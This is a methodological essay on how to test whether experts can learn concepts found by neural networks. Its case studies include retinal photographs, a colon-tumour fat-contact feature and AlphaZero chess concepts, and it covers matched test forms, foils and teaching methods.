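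The team trained a network on a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes. They then studied heat maps of the regions that most affected its answers, along with photographs altered to look more male or more female to the network. The vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, seemed more prominent in the male versions. From these impressions, the team wrote 14 specific hypotheses and tested each one by taking measurements on 100 new photographs. The measurements supported nine of them. When the team tested those nine on another 400 photographs and corrected for multiple tests, the results supported five. Male retinas had a greater total length of vessels, more branches, more branching points, more vessel coverage in the upper quadrant nearer the temple, and a darker area around the optic disc.

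These features are human hypotheses inspired by a network, not concept vectors, and the team did not test whether the network uses them. But the answer key is the patients' recorded sex, so it doesn't depend on the network's output.

For the teaching study, the team recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Everyone went through the same steps:

1. In the pre-test, participants saw 100 pairs of photographs, one male and one female, and chose the male one. They had no time limit and got no feedback.
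2. They watched a short presentation that described and illustrated the features, then practised on 50 pairs with feedback. This took about 15 minutes.
3. They took a 100-pair test again, without feedback.

| Average correct | Ophthalmologists | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-test | 51.6% | 52.0% |
| Practice with feedback | 74.3% | 80.2% |
| Post-test | 65.9% | 66.2% |

Neither group's pre-test score differed significantly from the 50% expected from guessing, so the ophthalmologists' 2,600 judgements showed no clear sign that they already had the skill. This is good evidence that the skill was new to them, but the features were not entirely new to science. Delavari and colleagues point out that other researchers had already measured about 40 properties of retinal photographs, found sex differences in the vessels and around the optic disc, and combined them to classify sex with 77.9% accuracy.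 Claiming that a concept is new therefore requires a literature search as well as a test of participants.

The researchers taught both groups, so the study has no untrained comparison group. This probably matters little, because participants got no feedback in either test and repetition alone is unlikely to have raised their scores from chance to 66%. A more important limitation is that nobody practised on the 50 pairs without first seeing the presentation. Feedback by itself can teach people to sort images, so the study can't separate the effect of the described features from the effect of practice.

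### When non-experts learn just as much

Both groups improved by about 14 percentage points. To explain this, Delavari and colleagues cite Biederman and Shiffrar's study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, which seemed to take years to master. Novices who learned one simple feature to look for soon did as well as the professionals. The hard part may have been finding the feature, as it may be with the retina.

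This is plausible, but experts and non-experts would also score the same if both had reached the highest score that the lesson allowed. The network's performance gives a rough idea of that limit. Delavari and colleagues report it as the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen male photograph as more male than a randomly chosen female one. The participants did almost exactly the same task. The network's AUC was 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another, so after 15 minutes of training people scored about the same as the lower of these.

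The five features may allow even less. Suppose that men and women differ on a feature by d standard deviations, and that the feature follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both sexes. Someone who always picks the photograph with the more male value is then right with probability

Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. On the 400 photographs, the largest of the five differences was d = 0.30, which gives 58%. If the five features were independent, a person who combined them perfectly would have an effective d equal to the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.55, which gives 65%. They are not independent, because a retina with more branches will usually have more branching points too, so the real limit is probably lower.

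Yet the participants, judging by eye, averaged 66%. Perhaps their test pairs showed larger differences than usual. On the earlier set of 100 photographs, one feature had d = 1.07, enough for 78% accuracy on its own. Or perhaps they picked up other cues while practising with feedback. Choosing between these explanations is hard because the main text doesn't specify which photographs the participants saw.

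The spread of the scores also suggests that everyone reached a similar limit. After training, the standard deviation was 4.0 points among the ophthalmologists and 3.7 among the non-experts. If everyone had a true accuracy of 66%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of up to 4.7 points on a 100-pair test. The scores therefore give no sign that some people learned more than others, and the task may have been one where expertise couldn't help. Medical training was unnecessary for this lesson, but experts might still have an advantage with a subtler concept.

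A non-expert group is still worth including when non-experts can attempt the task. If they learn as much as the experts, researchers can use them to compare versions of the lesson and save the experts for testing whether the concept is new. This is harder to do in chess, because people who don't play can't attempt the puzzles.

### Setting the level of skill

Researchers need some rule for who counts as an expert. Chess ratings provide an unusually good one. In medicine, researchers mostly rely on job titles and years of practice, and Furby and colleagues asked participants to rate their own ability. Delavari and colleagues report that their experts were all ophthalmologists, with an average age of just under 35, but not how long they had practised or in which specialty. They also tested both groups' memory for unfamiliar objects, and the groups did about equally well (81% and 78%). This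 makes it less likely that the non-experts had better general visual ability, which could have hidden an advantage of expertise. A short test of an established skill, such as spotting early diabetic eye disease, would have shown how skilled the ophthalmologists were.

The threshold also has to suit the difficulty of the test. If participants are too weak, they may score close to zero before and after the lesson, which is called a floor effect. A club player could understand why AlphaZero sacrifices its queen and still fail to find the move, because finding it requires calculating ten moves ahead. If participants are too strong, or the test is too easy, they may score close to the maximum before the lesson and have little room to improve, which is called a ceiling effect. The simplest precaution is to try the pre-test on a few people of the same skill level who will not take part in the main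 study.

Researchers may want to test a large number of people and recruit those who do badly, since they have the most to learn. Some of these people will have done badly through bad luck and would do better next time without any teaching, so researchers should give those they select a fresh pre-test instead of using their screening scores.

A small study is easier to interpret if participants have similar skill levels, because differences in skill then add less noise to the scores. Researchers can use a mixed group to study how learning depends on skill, but only with a reasonable number of people at each level.

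### A feature in colon tumours

Researchers studying colon cancer began with very few readers, and tested whether they could recognise a feature before testing whether it was useful. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to predict from microscope slides how long patients with colorectal cancer would survive. To find out what its predictions depended on, they used a second network to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups of similar-looking images. The group most strongly associated with a poor prognosis showed small clumps of tumour cells next to fat, and the researchers called this the tumour-adipose feature. The amount of it in a patient's slides predicted five-year survival almost as well as the full system, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68 in two sets of patients, compared with 0.70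 and 0.69.

The team then checked whether people could recognise the feature. Two pathologists and three other readers studied 50 example patches and practised on another 50 with feedback. They then classified 200 new patches, half of which the sorting algorithm had assigned to the feature. The pathologists agreed with the algorithm on 87.0% and 90.5% of patches, and the other three on 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%.

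As in the retinal result, the readers described as non-experts did at least as well as the specialists. But all five readers had co-written the paper, and the three non-experts included its first two authors. These three had probably spent more time thinking about the feature than almost anyone else. One of them, David Steiner, is listed among the board-certified pathologists in a later paper on the same feature. The 2021 paper's methods section calls the three "non-anatomic-pathologists", which is more accurate than "non-pathologists", the term used in its results section.

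There was also no pre-test. The feature is easy to describe, so a reader told only to "look for tumour cells next to fat" might have scored well without seeing any examples. The scores therefore show that people can recognise the feature reliably, but not how much they learned from the lesson.

L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, asked whether the feature still predicts survival when people score it. Two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years of experience in gastrointestinal pathology, studied the published examples and practised together on local cases. They then separately examined all the tumour slides of 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy, and scored the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread. The participants had to be pathologists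 because the claim concerned ordinary work with glass slides and a microscope.

They gave the same score in 72% of cases, and in 90% they agreed on whether the feature was widespread. They then settled their disagreements. By the final scores, patients with the feature in several places or more died at about 1.55 times the rate of the others at any given time (hazard ratio 1.55, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25). The hazard ratio for patients with widespread involvement, compared with those who had none, was 1.87, and it was 1.79 after adjustment for age, sex, tumour grade and several other factors. The evidence on deaths from the cancer itself was weaker, partly because there were only 36 such deaths.

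Both pathologists were again authors, but this matters less than it did in 2021 because they did not know which patients had died. Even if they wanted the feature to work, they could not easily have skewed the results in its favor. Their agreement is weaker evidence because they had trained together and discussed what should count. Two pathologists from different hospitals, working only from the published examples, might well agree less.

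### When other experts have found the same thing

Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had meanwhile noticed a similar feature under the microscope. They reported it in 2021, the same year the network's feature was reported, and named it SARIFA, for "stroma areactive invasion front areas". They define it as at least five tumour cells or one tumour gland directly touching fat cells at the tumour's advancing edge, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. Märkl, Reitsam and colleagues (2024), in *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, describe the two features as "very similar but not identical".

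In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 of the patches that Wulczyn and colleagues had published as examples of the network's feature, and found direct contact between tumour and fat in 117 (67%). In most of the rest, a little tissue, inflammation or mucus lay between the tumour and the fat. They found direct contact in all of the 25 most typical patches and in none of 125 patches without the network's feature. Wulczyn, Steiner and L'Imperio co-authored this comparison, so only the original discoveries were independent.

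The difference between the definitions may matter to patients. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues also looked at 138 tumours without direct contact, of which 45 had the network's broader feature. Those 45 patients did not have significantly worse survival than the rest, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group of this size. If direct contact is what predicts survival, the human definition is better, and the network's feature is a slightly less precise version of it.

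*Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* covers another network, trained to predict whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Krogue and colleagues describe its most predictive feature as fat and inflammatory cells with occasional tumour cells, and note that it resembles the tumour-adipose feature. However, when Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues reviewed 35 patches from that study, only 11 met the definition of SARIFA.

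There is now much more evidence on survival. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, pooled results from earlier studies and found a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01, in 5,932 patients) and 1.53 for death from any cause (1.39 to 1.68, in 4,545 patients). All the studies were retrospective, and Reitsam was an author of at least three of the six. More importantly, they examined the human-defined feature, so the results support the network's feature only to the extent that the two overlap.

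This convergence makes the network's feature less novel but more credible, because it is hard to dismiss a pattern as an artefact of one algorithm when pathologists found nearly the same thing without it. In 2021, a researcher could have recruited dozens of general pathologists, found that none of them knew the feature, and concluded that it was new to medicine, even though a group in Augsburg was already publishing on it. To support a claim of novelty, researchers should therefore find the specialists most likely to know the concept, show them some prototypes and ask whether they recognise anything. In chess, these might be opening theorists or writers of books on positional sacrifice, even if they are not the highest-rated players.

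### Authors and colleagues as participants

Researchers often recruit themselves because experts are busy and co-authors are available. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, tested whether a network could help ophthalmologists detect early diabetic eye disease. Three of the six readers were authors, and these three had also marked signs of disease on 65 photographs for another part of the study. Average accuracy rose from 61% without help to 76% with the network's prediction, and to 79% when the network also highlighted suspicious regions. The study tested assistance rather than teaching, because readers could see the network's output as they answered, but authors who serve as participants are no more independent in a teaching study. The paper gives combined results for the six readers. Reporting authors and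 outsiders separately would have been an easy way to check whether authorship affected the results, though a rough one with three people in each group.

| Study | People tested | Authors among them | Baseline measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delavari and colleagues | 57 | None reported | Yes |
| Wulczyn and colleagues | 5 | 5 | No |
| L’Imperio and colleagues | 2 | 2 | No |
| Djoumessi and colleagues | 6 | 3 | Yes |

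Authors who take part may already know the concept, which makes the pre-test meaningless. They may also try harder after the lesson than before it, or decide doubtful cases in favor of the result they expect. Hiding the correct answers from them, as in the Monza study, helps only with the last problem. The same concerns apply less strongly to colleagues, students and employees, who may have heard about the project. One of the four grandmasters had co-written papers on AlphaZero, though familiarity with its style would be as likely to raise his first score as his second.

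A sensible minimum is to exclude anyone who has seen the concept, its prototypes or the hypotheses, and to have someone outside the research team do the recruiting where possible. Researchers who want to thank participants with co-authorship can offer it after the post-test and say so in the paper.

### Hours and payment

The number of participants a study needs depends partly on how quickly each one can answer. The ophthalmologists in Djoumessi and colleagues' study took 12 to 16 seconds per photograph on average, so all 180 judgements took about 43 minutes. The grandmasters each produced only 24 to 32 scored answers in five hours. A researcher who studies slow, difficult decisions can get only a little data from each expert, so they have to recruit more experts, simplify the task or accept a very uncertain result.

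Long sessions can also hide some of what participants have learned, because the post-test comes last, when they are most tired. Holding the pre-test and post-test on different days avoids this, but gives participants time to look things up or talk to each other.

Delavari and colleagues do not report whether they paid their participants. Payment is worth reporting because it affects who takes part and how hard they try. An unpaid study may attract experts who already like working with AI. The simplest option is a flat fee, perhaps with a small bonus for each correct answer, at the same rate in both tests. Paying for improvement would be a mistake because participants could earn more by doing badly on the pre-test.

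### Privacy in a very small group

The preprint of the AlphaZero study names the four grandmasters and lists each player's scores in a separate unnamed row, so there are only 24 ways to match names to scores. Each player presumably knows their own scores, which leaves six ways to match the other three, and if two players share their scores with each other, only two ways remain. The preprint also describes one player's answers and reactions in some detail, which people who know the players' styles might recognise. Leaving the names out of the journal version can't undo this, since the preprint is still public.

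The team also withheld the players' individual answers to protect their privacy. Publishing every answer would be much safer in a study with 26 unnamed ophthalmologists, if the file left out details such as age and workplace. Larger groups therefore make results easier to check as well as more precise.

If a study has only a handful of experts, the researchers have to decide before recruitment whether to publish names, individual scores or both. They should ask permission for each separately and explain that scores may not stay anonymous if they publish both. Some experts will be happy to have their names attached to their results. Others may worry about their reputations and refuse to take part if a table might reveal how many puzzles they missed. Researchers should then leave out the names so that these experts are still willing to take part.

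## Selecting concepts and building matched test positions

A grandmaster with five hours available can answer about 30 hard positions, so a team should do as much checking as it can by computer before any experts take part. It needs to choose the concepts, draw positions that exemplify them, check the answers, match the positions for difficulty, split them into two forms and add foils. Each step removes candidates, so the team should start with far more than the study will use.

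### Does the concept change the network's choices?

Experts' time is too valuable to spend on a vector that the network ignores, so the first check is the amplification test mentioned earlier. To amplify a concept, Schut and colleagues replaced a layer's activations z with

(1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

where v is the concept vector, ‖z‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two vectors, and α and β set the strength of the push. They tried this on strategic ideas that people had already named, such as knight outposts and open files, using 100 positions and a list of good moves for each. Amplification led AlphaZero to choose the listed moves more often, and the vectors that best separated unseen examples produced the largest gains.

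This supports the method in general, but it doesn't show that the unnamed concepts taught to the grandmasters affected AlphaZero's choices. To test that, a team would need to amplify each concept on its own prototypes, taken from games not used to fit the vector. The network may already choose the right move in most of these positions, leaving little room for improvement, so subtracting the vector could be more informative. If the network relies on the concept, subtraction should make it miss more of the right moves but hardly change its choices in unrelated positions.

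Any large push will change some moves, so the team also needs to measure the effect of a meaningless push of the same size. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) made this comparison with the Leela Chess Zero network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They had noticed that its middle layers often find the solution to a puzzle, but the final layers then replace it with a safer move. To test whether a preference for safety was responsible, they took human concepts such as king safety and threats, and calculated the direction in activation space that makes the network favour each one. They then pushed the activations along these directions on 10,000 puzzles.

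The largest effect came from weakening the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats. The network then solved 92.4% of puzzles, up from 88.6%. At one fixed intervention strength, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. The researchers chose the strength on a random half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. They tested 50 random directions the same way, including the choice of the best strength. Three of the four safety-related concepts did much better than the average random direction.

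Beating random directions is only a minimum requirement, because many of the other concepts in the study beat them too, by smaller margins. Beating their average is also a lenient standard for a single candidate, so it is better to count how many of the 50 random directions the candidate beats. A meaningless vector has about a 1 in 51 chance of beating all 50, so a team that screens 200 vectors should expect about four to do so by luck, and should retest the winners on new positions.

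The random directions should also resemble the candidate vector. The AlphaZero vectors are sparse, so a fair control would have the same number of non-zero entries, which a team can get by shuffling the candidate's entries among the activations. A stricter control reruns the whole extraction after randomly swapping which line of play counts as preferred. If the resulting vectors steer the network just as well, the extraction method is capturing little about the concept.

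Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether their concepts only marked a type of move, by measuring how well each concept separated captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidate moves in the same position. Concepts that separated these moves well tended to steer the network somewhat better (the correlations were 0.45 and 0.37 on two measures), but three of the safety-related concepts steered it better than this could explain. The same check is useful before a teaching study, because if a vector does little more than separate quiet moves from captures, people can learn at most to play more quiet moves from its prototypes.

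A concept that passes should then go through filters like the AlphaZero study's tests of teachability and novelty. A new team would probably learn more from two or three concepts with many positions each than from 13 concepts with a few positions each, as in that study.

### Drawing prototypes and checking the answer key

The team should sample prototypes at random from the positions that meet the mathematical conditions, taking at most one from each game. Choosing the most attractive examples by hand would favour ideas that the researchers already recognise.

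Each test position also needs an answer key. For each prototype, Schut and colleagues required a line that was worse than AlphaZero's choice by at least 0.20 in estimated value, at least 10% in search visits, or both. This guarantees that a worse move exists, but another move may still be as good as AlphaZero's. In the puzzle they call uninformative, AlphaZero plays 65.Rd1 and the game ends in a draw. The grandmaster wanted to move the rook or the king to e1 instead, and the researchers say that many other moves were viable.

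Another of their puzzles has a similar problem. Black can force an immediate draw with 58...g4, which AlphaZero plays. The grandmaster objected that several other moves also draw without risk and give White chances to go wrong, so 58...g4 is the worst practical choice among the drawing moves. AlphaZero has no reason to prefer one drawing move to another, so the puzzle rewards players for guessing an arbitrary choice.

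A second strong engine will catch most of these cases. Stockfish is a good check on AlphaZero or Leela because it searches and evaluates positions differently, so it is less likely to make the same mistakes. If Stockfish's answer after a long search matches the key, the answer no longer depends on the evaluation of the network that supplied the concept. The team should drop any position where the two differ.

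More search makes an answer key more reliable, as does a second opinion. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's network found the solution in a middle layer but did not output it. When the full engine searched these puzzles, it played the right first move in 53.7% of them with a budget of 8 positions to examine, 92.0% with 128, and 99.1% with 2,048. A network's immediate choice is therefore a bad answer key, even when the network is very strong. A simple rule is to keep doubling the search and accept a test position only if the best move stays the same over the last few doublings.

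The team also has to decide how much better the best move must be than the second best. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compose puzzles and required a gap of 0.5 in winning chances. On the scale that the chess site Lichess uses for its puzzles, winning chances run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. If the second-best move leaves the game level, the best move must give an advantage of about three pawns.

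That works for tactical puzzles but would probably eliminate most positional ones. AlphaZero evaluates White as only slightly better in two of the grandmasters' puzzles, 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2. A threshold of 0.1, or about half a pawn in a level position, is more realistic if both engines' evaluations have to meet it. The team should set the threshold before seeing which positions pass. It can still keep a position with two equally good moves if both express the concept and both count as correct.

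### What to match

The pre-test and post-test should be equally hard for someone who has not had the lesson. Matching them on visible features makes this more likely, and five are worth recording for every position:

- **Game phase.** Players know the standard plans in many openings by heart, which helps them much less in the middlegame.
- **Material.** This includes who is ahead and which pieces remain, especially the queens.
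- **Quiet or forcing move.** Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, defines a quiet move as one that creates no new attack, gives no check, captures nothing and does not leave the moved piece free to take.
- **Depth of the idea.** Feng and colleagues record the search depth at which Stockfish first finds the final solution. They also compare a shallow evaluation with a deep one, because a large difference suggests that the right move looks bad at first.
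- **Expected human success.** This matters most and is the hardest to know.

Strict definitions help because chess players use these words loosely. Many would call 9.Bg5 a quiet move, but the bishop attacks a knight on f6, so Litman's definition excludes it.

Ordinary puzzle collections are a poor source of matched positions for concepts like AlphaZero's. Only 2.1% of Lichess puzzles are counter-intuitive by the measure that Feng and colleagues developed. Many puzzles also lack theme labels, including 26% of the 441,113 Chess.com puzzles that Nie, Badrinath and colleagues (2026) studied in *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

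Positions matched on visible features can still differ in difficulty. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* used 240 positions from Chess960, the variant with shuffled starting squares, which experts picked to match the complexity of a standard test suite. Concept vectors fitted to standard positions detected knight outposts with 83.6% accuracy in standard chess and 72.4% in Chess960. Vectors fitted and tested only on Chess960 positions reached just 72.5%, so the drop may not mean that the network's representation of outposts fails to carry over to unfamiliar positions. The new positions may have been harder despite the matching, or there may have been too few of them to fit good vectors.

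### Estimating difficulty

Puzzle sites provide the most data on what people find hard. Chess.com treats each puzzle like an opponent with its own rating, which rises when players fail the puzzle and falls when they solve it, until it settles. Nie and colleagues analysed a year of attempts, about 1.5 billion in all, or roughly 3,500 per puzzle. If P is the player's rating and D the puzzle's, the standard Elo formula gives

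expected success = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − P)/400))

A player should therefore solve about 24% of puzzles rated 200 points above them.

Newly extracted prototypes have no ratings, however, and putting them on a public site to collect ratings would let participants see them. *Predicting Chess Puzzle Difficulty with Transformers* (2024) describes *GlickFormer*, a model that estimates a puzzle's rating from the puzzle itself. The model learned from tactical puzzles, so its estimates for slow positional moves would be much less reliable.

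Pilot players give direct evidence of how hard the actual positions are, but a precise estimate requires many players. If half of all suitable players would solve a position, the success rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points with ten pilot players and 8 with 40. Pilot players also can't take part in the main study, which is a serious problem when only a few dozen people in the world are strong enough. Slightly weaker players can replace them if the team only needs to know which positions are harder than others.

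A third option is a model trained to predict human moves. The Maia models are the best known of these, and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents the current version, Maia-3. Given a position and both players' ratings, Maia-3 assigns a probability to every legal move. On 884,049 positions from online blitz games, the move it gave the highest probability was the one the person played 57.1% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the previous best model and 52.0% for Maia-2.

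To estimate difficulty, the team sets both ratings to the participants' level and reads the probability of the correct move. It also helps to repeat this at several ratings. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a checkmate in one move, with a puzzle rating of 1500, that the model missed at settings below 1500 and found at 1500 and above. A probability that rises with rating suggests that chess skill helps people find the move. If the probability stays near zero at every rating, people rarely play the move at any level, and the position risks a floor effect.

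Maia-3 has two weaknesses for a study of grandmasters. It was trained on blitz games, in which players have seconds for each move, whereas the AlphaZero participants had seven to ten minutes. It also predicts the very best players' moves less well. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) added engine search to Maia-3, which made little difference for players rated 2500 to 2800 on Lichess but raised accuracy in blitz games from 60.1% to 66.1% for those above 3000. Search helped most where the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical flaw that the human player avoided. Maia-3 therefore probably underestimates how often elite players succeed when the task is mainly calculation.

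Building a better model for this level from public data requires care. In the unfiltered games that Carlson collected from accounts rated above 3000, between 76% and 98% of the moves came from declared chess engines or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules.

The best plan is probably to rank the positions by difficulty with Maia-3 and check the ranking in a small pilot. Maia-3's probabilities needn't be accurate, because the team only has to pair positions of similar difficulty.

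### Building matched forms

Suppose that success rates vary from position to position with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If the team splits positions at random into two forms of n positions each, the difference between the forms' average success rates has a standard deviation of

25 × √(2/n)

This is about 18 points with four positions per form, and about a third of random splits will be more uneven than that. With sixteen positions per form, it is about 9 points.

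The AlphaZero study had four puzzles per concept in each phase, and its average gain was equivalent to 21 points. For any one concept, an unlucky split of the puzzles could easily have produced a gain that large without any learning. The average over all 13 concepts is much more reliable because the chance differences between splits partly cancel. Under the same assumption, their combined effect has a standard deviation of about 5 points.

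Pairing positions makes the test forms closer in difficulty without requiring more positions. The team sorts the positions by estimated difficulty, pairs neighbours, and puts one of each pair in each form. For example, eight positions might have estimated success rates of 10, 15, 30, 35, 50, 55, 75 and 80%. A very unlucky random split would put the four hardest in one form and the four easiest in the other, with averages of 22.5% and 65%. If the team pairs neighbours, the averages can differ by at most 5 percentage points. The team can make them equal by putting 10, 35, 55 and 75 in form X and 15, 30, 50 and 80 in form Y.

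These are only estimates, so the true difference will be larger. If r is the correlation between estimated and true difficulty, and the pairs match closely on the estimates, pairing multiplies the expected spread by √(1 − r²). For two forms of four positions, this gives:

| Correlation between estimated and true difficulty | Standard deviation of the gap between forms |
|---|---|
| 0 (same as a random split) | 18 points |
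| 0.6 | 14 points |
| 0.8 | 11 points |
| 0.9 | 8 points |

If estimated difficulty has a correlation of 0.8 with actual difficulty, four paired positions per form do as well as about eleven random ones. Mediocre estimates help only a little, so the team should use the pilot to check how accurate its estimates are.

Counterbalancing corrects for any remaining difference in difficulty between the two forms. Half the participants take form X before the lesson and form Y after it, and the other half take them in the opposite order. If the lesson raises scores by 20 points but form Y is 18 points easier, the first group will appear to gain 38 points and the second group 2. The average of the two gains is 20 points, which is the lesson's actual effect.

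Counterbalancing needs at least two people per concept, so a study can't use it if every participant gets different concepts. It also works best with a separate set of positions for the lesson. If players studied the puzzles they had just attempted, as in the AlphaZero study, the two groups would learn from different examples, and a difference in how well those examples teach could be mistaken for a difference in how hard the test forms are.

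### Keeping near-duplicates out of the post-test

A participant who has seen the solution to one position can solve a near-copy from memory. Feng and colleagues used two measures to stop their model from generating the same puzzle repeatedly, and both can also be used to detect near-copies among test positions. The first is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the text description of one board into that of another, which is roughly the number of pieces that differ. The second is the same count for the engine's main lines in the two positions, divided by the length of the longer line.

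The team should compare every test position with every position in the lesson, including those in the variations. Text comparison will miss positions that are flipped left to right or have the colours reversed, so the team should check for these versions too. The pre-test and post-test should never contain positions from the same game. The AlphaZero puzzles have been public since 2023, so a team reusing them should ask participants whether they already know them.

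### Foils

Suppose a player can narrow every test position down to two moves, one natural and one surprising. If the surprising move is always right, a player who notices this gets full marks without understanding the concept. If half the positions are foils in which the natural move is right, always choosing the surprising move scores 50%, and so does always choosing the natural one.

A good foil looks like a prototype but differs in the detail that makes the idea work. One way to build foils is to edit prototypes. Litman did something similar to study knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once. Litman moved the enemy king to a nearby safe square, which left an almost identical position where the knight attacked only the queen. The edited positions had to be legal, and the knight still had to be safe from capture.

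A team can also automate the search. Sandmann and colleagues adapted an earlier method that changes positions by adding, removing or moving single pieces. They kept an edit if it made the correct move much less likely in the full network but hardly changed its likelihood in a weaker one, which serves as a rough check that the position still looks the same on the surface. They found a suitable edit for about 86% of the puzzles that the full network had missed and 88% of those it had solved. A move can become less likely and still be best, so not all of the edited positions would work as foils, and each one needs the same engine checks as a prototype.

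Researchers can also use foils to test the concept before showing them to any human. If the concept vector scores a foil as highly as the original prototype, the vector probably tracks how the position looks rather than the reason for the move. Near misses exposed this weakness in Press and Golubev's machine-written chess rules.

The published AlphaZero puzzles are enough to build a small set around one concept. The moves and verdicts in the table come from Schut and colleagues, except for the queen retreat in the last row.

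| Role | Position | Correct move |
|---|---|---|
| Taught | White's 9th move | 9.Bg5, which provokes a pawn to h6 |
| Form X | White's 21st move in another game | 21.Qd2, which stops a knight from reaching e4 |
| Form Y | Black's 22nd move in a third game | 22...Bc6, which discourages a pawn advance to f4 |
| Foil | The taught position after 9.Be3 0-0 10.Nxd4 exd4 11.Qxd4 Ng4 | A queen retreat, such as 12.Qd2, instead of 12.hxg4 |

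The two test positions are a reasonable match. Both come from the middlegame, and in both the right move captures nothing, gives no check and prevents the opponent's most active plan. They look different enough that remembering one shouldn't help with the other. But nobody has published how difficult they are. The grandmaster missed 21.Qd2 before the lesson and found 22...Bc6 after it, which could mean that the lesson worked or that the second position is easier. Testing both positions on Maia-3 and a few pilot players would help to settle this, and counterbalancing the order of the positions would protect the result if one is harder.

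In the foil, Black's pawn is still on h7 and the queen sacrifice loses. A participant who has learned only that AlphaZero tends to sacrifice its queen will take the knight, while one who understands why the bishop went to g5 should retreat the queen.

Before using the set, researchers should also use Stockfish to confirm that 9.Bg5 is clearly better than 9.Be3, since many players would consider both moves good, and that at least one queen retreat in the foil is sound. The lesson should show the queen sacrifice with the pawn on h6 but not with the pawn on h7, or the foil will only test memory.

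People who have come to prefer sacrifices would fail this foil, but someone who always picks a quiet move would pass it. The test therefore also needs positions in which quiet moves are wrong. One of the other published puzzles would work, because White's best move is 21.Nc5, which puts a knight where a pawn can take it. The grandmaster looked at quieter moves such as a3 and Bf2 before finding it, and called it "by far the best move".

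## Designing the instruction and the comparison condition

With good test positions, a team can show that scores rose between the pre-test and the post-test. To find out why, the team has to control what the lesson contains and compare it with a condition that lacks only the part being tested. In the AlphaZero study, the lesson was an hour with the machine's solutions, and there was no comparison condition. A new study can control the lesson more closely and add a comparison condition.

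### Worked examples

A worked example consists of a position, the machine's move and the lines that follow from it. Its main advantage is that nobody has to put the concept into words. Schut and colleagues point out that chess players already learn this way, because coaches often give students a set of puzzles on one theme.

However, the choice of lines matters a great deal. The 9.Bg5 puzzle interested the researchers mainly because of the queen sacrifice, but the preprint shows the sacrifice in a separate analysis, not in the lines printed with the puzzle. After studying AlphaZero's solution, the grandmaster praised 9.Bg5 for more ordinary reasons, such as that a pawn on h6 gives White's advancing pawns a target. A team should check that every line in the lesson continues until the benefit of the idea is clear, and that the lesson shows what is wrong with the move most experts would choose.

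### Contrasting pairs

A contrasting pair puts a case where the concept applies next to a very similar one where it doesn't, so the learner can see which detail matters. Prototypes alone can't show where the concept stops applying. The 9.Bg5 position would make an excellent pair, with the pawn on h6 in one version and on h7 in the other, if the team doesn't need it as a foil.

Most of the evidence for this method comes from teaching people to tell similar birds apart. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), a program found which part of one bird's picture would most change a network's answer if replaced with part of another bird's picture. Learners saw these parts as feedback on nine training examples and then classified five new pictures without help. They averaged 78.8% correct, compared with 71.1% for learners who got no explanations. The difference was significant only at the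 87% confidence level, so it is weak evidence.

*SCOUT* (2020) reports a much larger effect with two species of warbler. Everyone answered "Don't know" throughout the pre-test. One group then studied ten pairs of pictures in which the researchers had darkened everything except the distinguishing parts, and averaged 95% on a 20-question test. Learners who saw undarkened pictures averaged 77%, and learners who saw randomly chosen parts lit, without being told the choice was random, averaged 60%.

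The random highlights served as a placebo, but they also made learning harder, because they hid many of the real differences between the birds and the researchers had told learners to ignore the dark areas. The real highlights added 18 percentage points compared with whole pictures, which is a fairer estimate than the 35 points they added compared with the random highlights.

The result also came from a single pair of species. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) used 155 pairs with 25 paid online workers, and hid the species' names because a name like "Red-headed Woodpecker" gives away the answer. Workers now got 77.4% correct with the *SCOUT* method, 76.7% with the 2019 method, and 80.5% with a new method that tries to highlight the same body part on both birds. When the researchers picked lesson pictures on which the new method was especially good at matching body parts, accuracy with that method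 was 82.1%, while accuracy with the other two fell to 62.8% and 64.3%. This suggests that matching parts helps people learn, but also that the choice of lesson examples can greatly change a result. A team that wants to compare two lessons fairly should choose examples by a rule that favours neither.

All these learners were novices, and ornithologists already knew the categories. I expect contrasting pairs to help experts too, but the bird studies can't show how much.

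### Why a verbal rule may teach something else

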